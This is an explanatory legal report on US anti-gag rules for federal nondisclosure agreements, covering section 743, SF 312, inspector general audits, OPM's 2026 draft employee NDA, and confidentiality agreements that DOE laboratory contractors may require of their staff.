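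It is debatable whether a new agreement violates the anti-gag law if it omits only the Office of Special Counsel. The NSA Office of the Inspector General decided that NSA's agreements did not violate it, because the Office of Special Counsel has no jurisdiction over disclosures of foreign intelligence or counterintelligence information. DOE could not easily use the same reasoning, since its federal employees can ordinarily take complaints to the Office of Special Counsel. That office's *OSC Strongly Enforces the Prohibition Against Employee Gag Orders That Chill Whistleblowing* (2024) also says that agreements must inform federal employees of their right to contact it.

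*The looser rule for intelligence work* covers a person "connected with" an intelligence activity who is not a government officer or employee. Her agreement may replace the standard statement with terms suited to the particular activity. It must still forbid her to disclose classified information from the activity without specific government authorization. It must also make clear that she may give Congress, an authorized official of an executive agency, or the Justice Department information essential to reporting a substantial violation of law.

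The minimum wording is much narrower than the standard statement. Nothing in it would reassure a contractor's analyst who wants to report gross waste, or a danger that breaks no law. Other statutes may protect her report, but the agreement need not mention them. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found that Form 4414 contains the current full statement, so the looser rule matters more for forms that individual programs write themselves.

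Subsection (b) covers older agreements. An agency may keep enforcing an agreement that met the requirements in effect when the person signed it. A physicist who signed SF 312 in 2015 does not need to sign again merely because Congress later added the Office of Special Counsel to the wording. An old agreement that did not meet the requirements of its time is not exempt, so an auditor has to compare each agreement with the rule in effect when it was signed.

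Subsection (c), the clause on fiscal 2014, bars spending on any agreement from that year that lacks "substantially similar language" to the statement. Fiscal 2014 ran from October 2013 to September 2014, soon after the 2012 act introduced the new wording. The clause looks like a transitional rule that Congress has kept copying. An agreement from those twelve months can closely paraphrase the statement but can't omit it. Subsection (b) probably wouldn't allow the omission either, because the 2012 act already required the statement by then.

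### The law in force in December 2026

Section 743 still applies even though fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, because Congress extended that year's funding with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law. The president signed it on September 2, and it funds agencies through December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

A continuing resolution normally extends both funding and the restrictions on it. The August 2 text of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) continues funding "under the authority and conditions" of the listed 2026 acts, including the one that contains section 743 and the one that funds DOE. An accurate citation in early December is therefore section 743 of Division E of Public Law 119-75, as continued by the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027.

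The law after December 11 depends on Congress. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that another continuing resolution was the most likely outcome, perhaps until February or March. A resolution in the usual form would extend section 743 again. A full-year act would probably contain its own version, possibly renumbered or reworded, so anyone drafting a form in 2027 should check the text.

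If funding lapses instead, the rider's status is less clear. A restriction in an appropriations act ordinarily ends with the period the act covers unless Congress clearly makes it permanent. The phrase "any other Act" extends section 743 to other agencies' money but not to later years. An agency should still keep the statement in its forms during a lapse, because section 2302(b)(13) and section 115 do not expire.

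### The permanent rule for federal employees

By 2012 Congress had been passing anti-gag riders for about 25 years. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the Senate report on the 2012 act described its aim as putting the rule into permanent law and making it enforceable. The act added the rule to the list of "prohibited personnel practices," things that federal officials with power over hiring, discipline and other personnel matters may not do. The rule took effect on December 27, 2012.

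The current text of section 2302(b)(13) forbids officials to implement or enforce a nondisclosure agreement that lacks the statement. It also forbids them to implement or enforce one that stops an employee from giving information about wrongdoing to Congress, the Special Counsel, an inspector general or an agency's internal investigators. An agreement can therefore contain the statement word for word and still be unlawful. For example, if an agreement contains the statement but also requires a manager's approval before anyone contacts the inspector general, the agency has to remove that requirement. The National Whistleblower Center (2026), an advocacy group, has cited this provision against a secrecy agreement that the Office of Personnel Management drafted for federal employees.

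The Office of Special Counsel enforces the rule and can investigate and press the agency to correct the document. If the agency refuses, the office can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order a correction. The office can also ask the board to punish the official responsible. According to the board's *Prohibited Personnel Practices*, penalties include a reprimand, removal, a ban of up to five years on federal employment, and a civil penalty of up to $1,000.

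An employee generally cannot take a missing statement to the board herself. She can raise it as a defense if the agency fires her, demotes her or takes another action she can appeal. If the agency retaliated against her for reporting wrongdoing, she has a separate whistleblower claim, which she can bring to the board after asking the Office of Special Counsel to investigate.

The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* lets an agency correct the omission without new signatures if the agreement predates December 27, 2012. The agency can enforce such an agreement against a current employee if it gives her notice of the statement, and against a former employee if it has posted the statement on its website with a list of the controlling laws and orders. The act makes no similar exception for later agreements.

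Section 2302(b)(13) does not apply at the CIA, the FBI, the NSA or several other intelligence agencies, and the president can exclude other units whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It also does not cover federal jobs that the government has exempted from the competitive service because of their policy-making character. The yearly rider has none of these exclusions, so the NSA Office of the Inspector General relied on section 743 when it concluded that the NSA must include the statement.

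Section 115 is also permanent, but it is easy to miss because the US Code prints it as a note under section 2302. It requires the statement in SF 312, Form 4414 and any other nondisclosure agreement "of the Government." It does not use the definition of "agency" that excludes the intelligence agencies, so on its face it covers their agreements too. It repeats the looser rule for non-employees in intelligence work and adds that their reports must protect intelligence sources and methods.

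### Whether the provisions protect laboratory contractor staff

Section 2302(b)(13) is part of the whistleblower law for federal employees, so it does not protect a physicist who works for Triad at Los Alamos. Triad's managers are not federal officials, so they cannot commit a prohibited personnel practice.

Section 115 helps the physicist because it covers the government's agreements, whoever signs them. SF 312 is a government agreement even when a contractor's representative accepts it. Section 743 also helps her because it names SF 312 and doesn't limit the ban to copies that civil servants sign.

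The better reading is that a contractor employee's SF 312 must contain the full statement if her work is outside intelligence. If section 743 protected only government employees, Congress would have had no reason to write a special rule for some non-employees. The statement does refer to "employee" rights, and an evaluation by the NSA Office of the Inspector General describes the required wording as applying to agreements that government officers and employees sign. But the evaluation excluded forms written only for people outside the government, and NSA's outside staff generally fall under the looser rule for intelligence work.

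Triad's own confidentiality agreement is a harder case. Section 115 does not cover it, because it is not a government agreement. Section 743 refers to "any other" nondisclosure agreement, and DOE reimburses Triad for the cost of running the laboratory, so a lawyer could argue that Triad uses appropriated money whenever it enforces the agreement. But Congress wrote section 742, the contractor confidentiality ban, for agreements between contractors and their staff, which suggests that it did not expect section 743 to cover them. A signer should not depend on section 743 here, though including the statement would do a drafter no harm.

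| Who signs what | Section 2302(b)(13) | Section 115 | Section 743 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DOE civil servant signs any agency agreement | Applies, with few exceptions | Applies | Applies |
| A contractor's employee signs SF 312 | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| A contractor's employee signs a government form for intelligence work | Does not apply | Looser rule | Looser rule |
| A contractor's employee signs the contractor's own agreement | Does not apply | Does not apply | Uncertain |

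Even where section 743 and section 115 clearly apply, a contractor's employee has no obvious way to enforce them. Neither gives her a right to sue, and the Office of Special Counsel generally cannot take her complaint. She can report the defective form to DOE's inspector general or to a member of Congress. This can work, though slowly. For example, NSA's inspector general began looking at the agency's agreements after an inquiry from Senator Charles Grassley.

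### SF 189 and the question the Supreme Court left open

The dispute behind the rider began in March 1983, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 84. The directive made a signed nondisclosure agreement a condition of access to classified information, and ISOO cites this requirement as the origin of today's form. ISOO then produced SF 189 for government employees and SF 189-A for contractors' staff and other outsiders.

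SF 189 covered "classifiable" as well as classified information. Critics objected that signers could not know which facts an official might later classify, so they might break the agreement by discussing information that was not yet classified. ISOO replied that "classifiable" meant only unmarked classified information and information awaiting a classification decision. Some employees still refused to sign.

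In December 1987, Congress sided with the critics and passed a rider for fiscal 1988 that barred spending on SF 189, on an earlier intelligence form, or on any other agreement that used the word "classifiable" or obstructed communication with Congress. The rider also protected signers who did not know that unmarked information was classified or under review for classification. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC's Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law* (2017) traces the 2012 rule to this series of riders, which it credits to Grassley.

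Later riders required agreements to include a statement that listed particular laws. The 2012 act replaced the list with the four subjects, so the statement doesn't go out of date whenever Congress passes or renumbers a whistleblower law. Much of the old list is still in paragraph 11 of SF 312, where the Office of the Director of National Intelligence moved it in 2013 to make room for the new statement.

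The American Foreign Service Association, which represents US diplomats, sued over the government's continued use of the old forms. In 1988 a federal district court ruled against the association, holding that the rider was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's authority over national security information. Later that year ISOO replaced SF 189 with SF 312, which does not use the word "classifiable."

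In *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), named for ISOO's director, Steven Garfinkel, the Supreme Court set aside the district court's ruling but did not uphold the rider. It told the lower court to decide first whether a live dispute remained, then whether the forms and the rider could be reconciled, and to reach the constitutional question only if it could not avoid it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can use its control of federal spending to restrict the president's secrecy agreements.

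A future administration could raise the same objection to section 743, but its case would probably be weaker than the government's was in 1988. The first rider limited which secrets an agreement could cover, while the current one mostly requires agreements to acknowledge laws that already apply.

### Void, or only unenforceable

The three provisions restrict, to different degrees, what the government can do with a noncompliant agreement. None of them makes the agreement void, or without legal effect from the start.

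Section 743 is the broadest. If the statement is missing, the agency may not spend appropriated money to enforce any part of the agreement. Almost every enforcement step uses appropriated money. Suing a signer for her royalties, for example, uses it to pay the Justice Department lawyer. An official who spends the money anyway may also violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend funds that Congress has not made available. But the agreement still exists, and the agency can replace it with one that complies.

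Section 115 is milder than section 743, because it bars the government from enforcing a defective agreement only "to the extent" that the agreement is inconsistent with the statement. If a form without the statement forbade a signer to discuss a project with any outsider, section 115 would prevent the agency from enforcing it against her for reporting fraud to an inspector general, but not for selling the design to a competitor. Section 743 would bar the agency from spending money to enforce the form in either case.

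Those results are consistent because one provision governs what is enforceable and the other governs what the government may pay for. The fiscal 1988 rider stated that the unobjectionable parts of an agreement remained enforceable. Section 743 has no such sentence, which counts against any argument by an agency's lawyer that Congress cannot have meant to give up a whole agreement over one missing paragraph. Soon after the 2012 act, the Merit Systems Protection Board reviewed its own decisions and those of its appeals court and found no precedent in which an employee claimed that a nondisclosure agreement had stopped her from blowing the whistle.

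Some agencies try to fix a missing statement by issuing a notice. EXIM's *Whistleblower Protection and Non-Disclosure Policies, Forms or Agreements*, from the government's export-finance bank, tells staff to read any agreement that lacks the statement as though it included it. A signer can quote the notice if the agency later claims that her agreement overrides her rights. The notice helps the agency less, because the 2012 act allows repair by notice only for agreements that predate the act, and the test under section 743 is whether the agreement itself contains the statement.

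Even if the statement is missing, the criminal statutes still bar the signer from disclosing secrets. The omission does give her a defense if the government tries to enforce the agreement, and a reason to ask for a corrected form.

### Four documents

A Los Alamos physicist signed the July 2013 version of SF 312 in 2016. Sections 115 and 743 apply even though she works for a contractor, because SF 312 is a government form. The form contains the statement as worded in the 2012 act, which does not mention the Office of Special Counsel. It still passes because section 743 accepts an agreement that met the requirements in effect on the day she signed.

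A DOE civil servant signed a project secrecy form in March 2014. The form paraphrased the statement but covered all four subjects and the closing sentence. Because it was signed in fiscal 2014, it probably satisfies the rider as "substantially similar." Section 2302(b)(13) makes no such allowance, so DOE would be wise to ask the employee to sign a version with the exact words.

At Lawrence Livermore, a contractor's analyst clicks "I agree" on a government screen before she opens a file on a foreign weapons program. The screen's only text forbids her to discuss the file with anyone outside the program. It counts as a nondisclosure agreement despite its format. She qualifies for the looser rule, so the full statement is not required. But the screen fails the looser rule because it does not make clear that she may report a substantial violation of law to Congress or an authorized official. The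 government should add that wording, though using the full statement would be simpler.

Finally, a supervisor at the National Energy Technology Laboratory emails his staff, all civil servants, that nobody may talk to "outside parties, including auditors" about a delayed project. The email is an informal nondisclosure policy without the statement. Adding the statement would not be enough, because the staff could reasonably take "auditors" to include the inspector general's auditors. He should withdraw the instruction and, if the project involves information that needs protection, send a new one that names the information, includes the full statement and leaves the staff free to speak to investigators. If he refuses, any of the staff can complain to the Office of Special Counsel.

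## How federal agreements have failed the test

Many federal agreements still lack the anti-gag statement, decades after Congress passed the first rider. Much of the evidence comes from repeated compliance inquiries by Senator Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican behind the rider. In 2014 he surveyed 15 executive departments. Grassley (2026) recalls that only the Treasury could document full compliance. Eight departments showed partial compliance, two could not show even partial compliance, and four, including the Justice Department, did not answer.

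Ten years later, in letters dated March 11, 2024, Grassley (2024) asked inspectors general to check every nondisclosure policy, form and agreement at their agencies. He later said he had written to 76 inspectors general, and several published what they found.

### What the inspectors general found

The Justice Department's review covered the most documents. For its *Review of the Department of Justice's Nondisclosure Policies, Forms, and Agreements* (2025), the DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked eight of the department's components, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, for the nondisclosure documents they were using on May 3, 2024. The components sent 89 that they thought might need the anti-gag statement. Three had the full current text and 19 had an older version. The components corrected 14 documents before the review ended in April 2025.

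Not all of the other 67 were violations, because the components disagreed about what counted as a nondisclosure document and the FBI sent some that were out of scope. The inspector general did not think anyone had left the statement out on purpose.

FEDweek's *Anti-Gag Order Language Found Missing in another Agency, This Time USDA* reports that the Agriculture Department's inspector general found 11 of the 42 agencies and staff offices with nondisclosure documents out of compliance. This figure is not directly comparable with the Justice Department's, which looks much worse, because it counts offices rather than documents.

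The National Security Agency (NSA) did worst. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the NSA Office of the Inspector General searched the agency's files for words such as "nondisclosure", interviewed staff from four offices and read 11 policies. It found five agreements that NSA had written itself. Four did not mention whistleblowing, including one for test supervisors and one for advisory board members. The fifth, called the Security Agreement, mentioned whistleblower protections but lacked the current statement. It probably matters most, because new employees must sign it along with SF 312 and Form 4414. Five more documents implied a duty of secrecy without being labelled nondisclosure agreements, and they also lacked the statement, so none of the ten passed. The evaluation did not cover forms written only for people outside the government.

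The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, needed to send a notice of the new statement to employees who had signed SF 312 before its July 2013 revision. Auditors searched the NRC's records between May and August 2024 and found no sign that it had ever sent one. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) concluded that the agency could not enforce the forms of more than 1,800 employees. It also found that three memoranda and a template for use with other agencies, and a security form for the NRC's own staff, lacked the statement.

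The NRC emailed the notice to 1,379 affected employees on December 20, 2024. The NRC Office of the Inspector General accepted this as fully resolving the problem, and its published follow-up does not explain why the number had fallen. The security form was not corrected until December 30, 2025.

The same inspector general audits the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency that oversees safety at DOE's defense nuclear sites. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) examined the five agreements the board issued between April 2019 and April 2024, along with 90 copies of SF 312 that staff signed in those years. It concluded that the board had complied.

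The auditors then looked back to 2012 and found more serious problems. In June and July 2015, board members made staff sign agreements that lacked the statement as a condition of attending closed meetings that were part of their ordinary work. The order to sign for the July meeting came a day late. Staff also noticed that the agreements barred them from discussing sensitive information with board members and colleagues, but not with anyone else.

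The inspector general recommended that the board notify current staff who had signed agreements without the statement. This follows guidance from the Office of Special Counsel, which accepts an email notice as a way to correct the omission. But the 2012 act allows that only for agreements that predate it. A new signature would be safer for the 2015 agreements and for any SF 312 that an employee signed on the old form in early 2013.

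The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general answered Grassley on May 7, 2024. According to a letter from Grassley and Senator Ron Johnson (2024), the answer cited a 2018 report that many of the department's settlement agreements lacked the statement. So this inspector general thought settlements needed the statement, while the Justice Department's inspector general left settlements out of its review.

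The answer also showed that the department had told employees not to give documents directly to the inspector general until its lawyers had reviewed them. Section 2302(b)(13) separately forbids such an instruction, so adding the statement would not make it lawful.

### Five causes, and how to spot them

Some agencies could not produce a list of their agreements when asked. NSA had no list. The safety board could not find some of its agreements because each office kept its own. The US Marshals Service, part of the Justice Department, had to search one division at a time. An auditor should treat any count from such an agency as a minimum.

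At some agencies, no office is responsible for checking agreements, and the lawyers say they review them when asked. That was the practice at NSA and the safety board, whose lawyers could not say whether they had seen the 2015 agreements. In December 2012, the NRC's lawyers summarized the new act for the commissioners and wrote that they knew of no agreements it would affect, although every cleared employee signs SF 312.

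When no one is responsible for fixing a known defect, it can also remain after a warning. Before the formal evaluation, the whistleblower coordinator in the NSA inspector general's office told the agency about possible violations, checked again later and found that it had not made the necessary changes.

Some agreements fail because they use old templates. A statement comes from an old template if it mentions reports to an inspector general but not to the Office of Special Counsel, which Congress added to the required statement in January 2021. All 19 older versions at the Justice Department left out the Office. If a statement lists statutes instead of the four subjects, its wording is probably even older.

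The inspectors general disagree about how much this gap matters. The NSA inspector general excused it because the Office of Special Counsel cannot review intelligence disclosures. The Justice Department inspector general wanted every such document corrected and stated no exception for the FBI, which, like NSA, is outside section 2302(b)(13). The Justice Department inspector general's view fits the law better, because section 743 prescribes the wording and contains no exception for government employees who do intelligence work.

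*Electronic acknowledgments.* The NSA's paper agreement for access to certain compartmented information, Form 4414, has the statement. But staff usually click to accept its electronic replacement, a "brief sheet" that an individual office has filled in from a template. The template lacked the statement, and two officials who opened their own sheets during interviews found it missing there too. To catch this, an auditor has to watch someone go through the process on screen.

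*Disguised agreements.* Some documents contain a promise of silence but aren't titled as nondisclosure agreements. The NRC's Form 176A, for example, is called a "Security Acknowledgement", and the agency was revising it to serve as a nondisclosure agreement for people who use its systems. Searching for phrases such as "will not disclose" should find more of these documents than searching by title.

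Officials who silence staff can sometimes lose money over it. Grassley's 2026 letter describes how officials at the Department of Housing and Urban Development stopped a regional director from communicating with Congress. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office decided that paying part of those officials' salaries had violated a related rider, section 713 of the 2012 appropriations act. In 2017 the department began trying to recover the money.

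### The Department of Energy's missing answer

It is unclear whether DOE's inspector general answered Grassley's request. None of these audits covers DOE, and Grassley's 2026 letter does not list the inspectors general who replied.

DOE's website has an outdated copy of the statement, which gives some reason to ask. Even a complete answer might not cover the agreements that laboratory contractors write for their own staff, because Grassley asked about documents "specific to your agency."

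### The draft agreement for all federal employees

The audits dealt mostly with forms that agencies had neglected. On May 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the civil service, proposed a new one. It requested comments on a draft nondisclosure agreement that any agency could use for new and current employees (OPM 2026). The signed form would go into the employee's permanent personnel file.

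OPM argues that leaks are widespread and harmful. Its notice cites disclosures of planned immigration raids, a US raid on Venezuela before it happened, and the personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees. It also points out that the Supreme Court has adopted nondisclosure agreements. In an OPM press release, the agency's director, Scott Kupor, argued that private employers routinely require such agreements and that the government should not have a lower standard. OPM also maintains that the draft creates no new restrictions and only records duties employees already have.

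Several of these examples are weak evidence for a new form. Plans for a secret raid would normally be classified, so SF 312 would cover them, and the Privacy Act already protects personal details in government records. The draft would do more to protect internal policy papers. Two of OPM's examples of that kind are news stories about its own plans, one reporting other agencies' criticism of its overhaul of performance management and the other reporting draft rules giving it more power to fire employees. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), from a group of former environmental officials, adds that political appointees could just as easily have been the source of several of the leaks.

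The people who commented on the draft quoted its terms at length. They include the Niskanen Center (2026), a think tank, Protect Democracy (2026), which wrote with other advocacy organizations, and AFGE and AFSCME (2026), two unions that represent federal employees. From their quotations, the draft compares with SF 312 as follows:

| Term | SF 312 | OPM draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Classified, or awaiting a classification decision | Nonpublic, confidential or proprietary, whether marked or not |
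| Duration | Until the government releases the signer in writing | Five years after the employee leaves |
| Unclassified information after leaving | No restriction | Written permission needed if the information is covered |
| Royalties the government can claim | From unauthorized disclosures of classified information | From any disclosure that violates the agreement |
| Court orders | The government may seek one | The same, and the employee agrees in advance that even a threatened breach causes irreparable harm |
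| Anti-gag statement | Complete in the current version | Omits the Office of Special Counsel |

### Objections to its scope and penalties

The draft's definition of confidential information includes internal operations, personnel matters, procurement and "pre-decisional or deliberative material", and the list is expressly not exhaustive. The definition ends with a qualification that the material "should not be disclosed under applicable law", regulation or government-wide policy. This qualification may apply only to the last item, in which case the agreement covers almost anything an agency has not published. OPM could argue that it limits the whole definition to information that another rule already protects.

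The Niskanen Center gives the example of a former grant officer who explains at a public event how her office cut processing times from 100 days to 10. Other agencies would want to hear this, but it is information about internal operations that had not been public, and the draft does not make clear whether she needed written permission to share it. The center also objects that the government already has rules for sensitive unclassified information, under the label "controlled unclassified information", and that a second, vaguer category would undermine them.

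The Environmental Protection Network objects that the draft does not distinguish accidental disclosures from deliberate ones. The draft lacks even the knowledge requirement in the government's older rule on SF 312. The network also objects that the draft has no exception for emergencies. In January 2022, a fire at a North Carolina fertilizer plant forced about 6,500 people to evacuate, and officials used air-monitoring data to decide when it was safe to resume activities. The network fears that federal experts who had signed the agreement would hesitate to share such data.

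OPM's claim that nothing changes seems inconsistent with the penalties in its draft. The Niskanen Center points out that the draft would require former employees to ask permission and sign over royalties, and would let the agency seek a court order without posting a bond or proving damages. The draft does more than record existing duties, because it extends SF 312's assignment of royalties to unclassified information. If the draft conflicts with another obligation, the stricter term prevails.

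The commenters disagree about one penalty clause. The Environmental Protection Network complains that the draft sends every dispute to the federal district court in Washington. Protect Democracy quotes milder wording, in which that court is "an appropriate forum" and the employee consents to being sued there. That wording would not obviously rule out other courts.

Employees may not have much choice about signing. OPM calls the form optional, but this means that agencies can choose whether to use it. According to the unions, the draft includes a warning that an employee who refuses to sign could lose her job and be barred from future federal employment. But OPM asks the public in its notice what agencies should do about people who refuse, so it may not have settled the question. In separate proposals, OPM would consider refusal to certify compliance with nondisclosure obligations when judging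 fitness for federal employment, and would hear the resulting appeals itself instead of leaving them to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

The unions also worry about the term "personnel matters", because they represent members on these matters. An employee facing dismissal needs to show her union the agency's procedures and her own records. The unions asked OPM to withdraw the draft or, failing that, to add a sentence protecting what employees tell their unions.

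Protect Democracy and the unions also argue that the draft violates the First Amendment. They rely on *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on federal employees accepting payment for speeches and articles. Protect Democracy concedes that the Court has not applied its full test for prior restraints, which are restrictions imposed before speech occurs, to government employees. The argument is probably strongest against the rule for former staff, because the government has less interest in controlling people who no longer work for it.

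### Its whistleblower clause

Grassley objected that the draft contains most of the anti-gag statement but leaves out the Office of Special Counsel, and he told OPM to add the office immediately. The draft fails the test on this point. It is a new form, so it cannot rely on older wording. Most of the employees who would sign it can take complaints to that office, so NSA's argument about jurisdiction does not help OPM.

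He also wants the statement moved from section 3 to the end, next to the signature, so that employees see it as they sign. That would be sensible, but the law does not prescribe where the statement goes.

Protect Democracy's objection would remain even if OPM corrected the wording. The draft lets employees disclose covered information "only as authorized by law, rule, regulation, and applicable Agency policies and procedures," whereas the whistleblower statute protects disclosures of wrongdoing by default, with exceptions.

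OPM can answer that the whistleblower statute is itself a law and that its notice recognizes protected disclosures. That answer works for an employee who goes to an inspector general, but less well for someone like Robert MacLean, the air marshal. No law authorized him to talk to a reporter, and he won because none specifically prohibited it, so an employee in his position who took the draft literally would have kept quiet.

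Protect Democracy also worries about people who have already blown the whistle. The form warns that a false certification can be a crime, but OPM has not clearly stated that signing doesn't certify anything about past disclosures. An employee who once made a lawful report might fear prosecution for signing if the agency disputed that the report was lawful.

Some critics think no version of the agreement would be worthwhile. Five law professors (Arnow-Richman, Fenster and colleagues, 2026) argue in *Comment on OPM's Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* that existing law already covers sensitive information and that another contract would mainly discourage lawful disclosures. The Niskanen Center shares OPM's aim of protecting information but would prefer better annual training.

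### Comments, bills and current status

OPM had received more than 30,000 comments by the end of June, according to *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026). The agency has promised to consider them before finalizing the form and may change the text.

Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills in response. In September, Virginia Democrats proposed letting federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for violating a nondisclosure agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). Employees mostly lack a way to reach court now.

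Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Greg Landsman of Ohio, both Democrats, introduced the second bill in November. It would bar OPM from spending federal money to finalize or implement the draft agreement, the same method Congress used against SF 189 in 1987. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

The agreement was still a proposal on November 16, when *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* (Wagner, 2026) covered the second bill. An agency that told its staff the draft was a government-wide requirement would therefore be wrong.

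### Whom it would reach at the Department of Energy

If OPM finalizes the form and DOE chooses to use it, DOE's federal employees would sign it, including the civil servants at the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the officials who oversee the other 16 laboratories.

OPM's form would not cover a physicist who works for a contractor at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge. OPM's press release mentions "covered employees and contractors", but the formal notice describes a form for federal employees, and the terms that commenters quote bind an "Employee" to an "Agency". The plan to store the form in federal personnel files also suggests that it is for federal employees.

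The draft could still affect a laboratory contractor indirectly. Suppose an engineer leaves the National Energy Technology Laboratory for a job with Triad at Los Alamos. For five years she might need DOE's written permission to tell her new colleagues about an unpublished research plan from her old job, even though DOE pays for the work at both laboratories.

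## What a laboratory contractor may make its own staff sign

Laboratory contractors also write their own confidentiality agreements, and Congress has not prescribed wording for them. The main limit aimed at federal contractors is section 742 of the fiscal 2026 act, the contractor confidentiality ban. It applies to the laboratories through a clause in their DOE contracts.

### The agreements, from hiring to departure

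*Confidentiality and invention terms* are usually a condition of employment. The confidentiality terms protect business information, such as bids and supplier prices, and inventions that the contractor may want to patent. The invention terms require staff to tell their employer what they have invented, and federal patent rules require contractors to have technical staff agree in writing to do so promptly. At Lawrence Berkeley, for example, staff sign the University of California's Patent Acknowledgment, which also assigns their inventions to the university.

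*Partner agreements* cover joint research with companies. They are usually cooperative research and development agreements, which let the partners keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The contractor and the company sign the agreement, but the contractor may also ask each researcher on the project to sign a promise to follow the agreement's secrecy terms.

*Investigation notices* require witnesses in an internal inquiry to keep their interviews confidential. This is reasonable, because witnesses who discuss their interviews may change their accounts. But the people who sign these notices often know about the suspected fraud, so a badly worded notice can do more harm than a badly worded hiring form.

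In *settlement and severance agreements*, an employer pays someone to drop legal claims or leave quietly. These agreements often include a promise to keep the terms secret, and sometimes a nondisparagement clause.

Under federal acquisition rules, a contractor whose employees help an agency with buying decisions, such as evaluating bids, must have those employees sign a nondisclosure agreement covering nonpublic information they see in that work.

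### What section 742 bans

Section 742 bars federal money for a contract, grant or cooperative agreement with any entity that requires employees or contractors "seeking to report fraud, waste, or abuse" to sign internal confidentiality agreements that stop them from lawfully reporting it. The ban covers only reports to federal investigators or law enforcement officials whose agency has designated them to take such reports. DOE's inspector general clearly qualifies, and so does the FBI.

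The rule bans agreements "prohibiting or otherwise restricting" reports, so an agreement can break it without mentioning investigators. For example, a promise to get the legal department's approval before speaking to any outsider restricts reports to the inspector general, even if the department would always approve.

Section 742 has an exception for SF 312, Form 4414 and other forms that a federal agency issues to protect classified information, so a contractor can keep collecting SF 312 from its staff. The exception does not cover a secrecy pledge the contractor wrote itself, even if the pledge concerns classified work. Classified information is still protected, because the section covers only employees who report "lawfully", and emailing classified evidence to a public hotline is not lawful.

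The phrase "seeking to report" makes the ban very narrow if read literally. A contractor could argue that the ban covers only agreements imposed on people who are already trying to report something, not a form that every new employee signs. The contract clause removes most of this problem.

### The clause in the laboratory contract

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for contracts, puts the ban into clause 52.203-19, *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017). The clause bars a contractor from requiring employees or subcontractors to sign *or comply with* an agreement that restricts lawful reports to investigators. It omits the words "seeking to report," so it covers routine hiring forms. Unlike section 742, it protects only reports of fraud, waste or abuse related to the performance of a government contract.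 This limit rarely matters at a national laboratory, where nearly all the work is done under such a contract.

The contractor must also tell current employees and subcontractors that any conflicting restrictions in older agreements are no longer in effect. The rest of each agreement remains in effect. The contractor must also include the substance of the clause in its subcontracts, and the definition of a subcontractor includes consultants and suppliers.

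Bidders make a matching promise before they win a contract. Provision 52.203-18, *Prohibition on Contracting with Entities that Require Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements* (2017), makes a company ineligible unless it represents that it will not require such agreements. The contracting officer, the federal official who manages the contract, may accept the representation without reading the company's forms unless there is reason to question it.

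The FAR requires the clause in all new contracts except personal services contracts with individuals. Agencies also had to add it to existing contracts before committing money from fiscal 2015 or later to them. The contracts for all 16 contractor-run laboratories should therefore include it. An employee can check the copy of the contract that DOE or the laboratory publishes. The clause is usually in Section I and may appear only as a number and a title.

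The clause cites the first version of the contractor confidentiality ban, which was "section 743 of Division E" of the fiscal 2015 appropriations act. In the fiscal 2026 act, section 743 of Division E is the anti-gag rider, which covers government agreements. An auditor who looks up the number in the current act could wrongly conclude that a contractor's hiring form must include the anti-gag statement.

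The government has been rewriting the whole FAR since 2025. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 3 Crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that the rewrite keeps the clause and its number. The rewrite also drops "seeking to report" from the FAR's own description of the ban, so the description now matches the clause more closely. It cannot change section 742, which still has the phrase. A university with a DOE grant has no FAR clause in its award, so it could still rely on the narrower reading.

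The clause's number may change. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, formally proposed parts of the rewrite on June 23, 2026. These include Part 3, which contains the policy behind the clause (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the council is considering moving every clause to a new subpart, where the numbers would begin with 52.4. A search for "internal confidentiality agreements" will find the clause under either number.

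Section 742 is a yearly provision, in force until December 11 under the same stopgap law as section 743. When regulators proposed the clause in the Federal Register (2016), they planned to amend the FAR if an appropriations act ever omitted the ban. The clause has no end date, so if the ban lapsed, a laboratory contractor would probably still have to obey the clause until DOE changed the contract. The Defense Department's acquisition rules, *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, cite a separate ban in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 that does not depend on yearly funding. That ban covers only Defense Department contracts, so it does not help staff at DOE laboratories.

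### Which of the contractor's agreements the clause covers

The clause defines an internal confidentiality agreement as any agreement or other written statement that the contractor requires employees or subcontractors to sign "regarding nondisclosure of contractor information." Hiring agreements and signed investigation notices fit this definition.

Whether the ban covers a promise to protect a research partner's data is less clear. Because the data belong to the partner, a contractor could argue that they are not "contractor information." But the ban's purpose suggests that it does cover such a promise, since a researcher may need the data to show that the partner defrauded the government.

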